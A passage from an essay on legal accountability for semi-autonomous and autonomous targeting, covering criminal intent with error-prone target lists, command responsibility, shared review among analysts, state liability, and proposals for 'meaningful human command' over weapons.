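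Suppose an officer knows that one name in ten is wrong. For any single name, he believes there is a 90 percent chance that the target is a militant, which is far from knowing that the target is a civilian. But if the errors are independent, a list of 44 names has a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁴) of including at least one wrong name, so an officer who approves the whole list can be virtually certain that it contains a mistake. A prosecutor might argue that this is knowledge. The defence would answer that he meant to kill a militant each time and that the law judges each attack separately. The defence's argument fits the wording of the crime better, but it lets an army excuse each mistaken killing as an honest error even when it was nearly certain that the list contained errors.

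The rule on intent also discourages reviewers from opening the file. An analyst who never opens it can claim that she believed the label, as long as she had no suspicion, but she can no longer claim this if she opens it and finds reason for doubt. Many legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge, but a complacent analyst isn't avoiding the truth when she skips the file because she expects to find nothing wrong.

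### Commanders and shared review

Command responsibility seems to offer a way round this. Article 28 of the court's statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" covers some negligence, so a commander could not escape liability by staying ignorant.

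However, the article requires a crime by the commander's subordinates. If his analysts were only mistaken, they committed no crime, and he isn't liable under this rule, however badly he organised their work. Their complacency can therefore protect him as well as them. The software doesn't count as a subordinate. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly, for example with ordering attacks that he knew would strike civilians. That charge is more plausible against a commander who saw the error rate and dropped the checks than against one who never asked for the error rate.

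With five reviewers, the knowledge is also divided among them. Suppose the analyst has seen a child but thinks the strike is off, while the commander knows the strike is coming but has heard nothing about a child. If one person knew both facts, that would be enough to convict. But criminal law judges each of them only on what he or she personally knew and intended. The analyst may also have no duty to verify the target, because that duty falls on those who plan or decide on the attack.

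In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest the controls to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the people who designed the system. The public reaction to the Uruzgan transcript was a little like this, since it focused on the drone crew and overlooked the command posts.

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, even if no one proves criminal intent. This would suit shared review, because victims would not have to find out which of the five made the decisive mistake. It would also give governments a financial reason to count their reviewers' errors. But a rich state might simply pay, and its generals might change nothing if they never see the bill.

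### Heller's objection

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that most critics who demand human control compare machines with an idealised person who sees accurately, reasons soundly and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all on a battlefield. Real soldiers have biases, get tired and follow the group. Heller thinks any standard for machines should be based on how these soldiers perform.

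Much of the evidence on reviewers supports him. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from their system, and the people watching the Uruzgan convoy reported two children as one adolescent, an error that software did not cause. Anyone who defends human control on the grounds of human compassion has to explain why hours of attention from experienced people didn't save the convoy's passengers.

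This objection is weaker than it may seem, because people's mistakes don't prove that a machine would make fewer, and nobody has tested an autonomous weapon on the Uruzgan video. A faulty rule in a program can also put the same kind of error in every list it produces, whereas a careless analyst spoils only her own. And some of the case for human control is about accountability, which a more accurate weapon doesn't provide. People who lose relatives in a strike may want somebody to answer for it.

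Heller is also writing about autonomous weapons. The comparison is different for semi-autonomous weapons, because the reviewer works with the machine instead of replacing it. A reviewer who misses many of the software's errors may still catch enough to be useful. His evidence is stronger against governments' claim that human approval is a guarantee than against human approval itself.

### Human command instead of human control

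If people supervise badly in the last few seconds, they could make the important decisions earlier. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on military ethics, proposes this in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She bases the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want while they can still decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before an operation, with time to think and take advice. The weapon would then act within that directive when events moved too fast or too slowly for anyone to pay proper attention.

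"Command" is a better word than "control" for what senior officers already do. They decide how many sources a target needs, how many civilian deaths to accept and how many names an officer should clear in a day. In Gaza, those decisions probably affected more lives than the attention of any single reviewer. Rules on command would also identify who made each decision. In the case of the five reviewers, the commander would have to state beforehand who can stop the strike and for what reasons.

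An advance directive for a Patriot battery might bar automatic fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles when the enemy is thought to have none. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown made a similar point about the software's criteria. A commander could have weighed this calmly before the war, which the crew could not do in one minute.

One reply is that nobody can decide in advance about facts that don't exist yet. Nobody writing orders for the Kabul strike cell that morning could have known that Ahmadi's children would run into the courtyard, so someone or something had to notice them when they did. The directive could only have required a person to look for children and given that person the power to stop the launch, which brings back control in the ordinary sense.

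"Command" could also become the easier word for governments that want fewer obligations. A state could say that a general remained in command of an operation even if no one examined any of the targets. Campaigners have already noticed a similar shift in Geneva, where an event beside the September talks was partly about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA, 2026). Devitt's version of command is more demanding because it requires careful deliberation before the weapon is used. A treaty that adopted her term would need to keep that condition, and would still need a rule for what an analyst must do when a target file shows a school.
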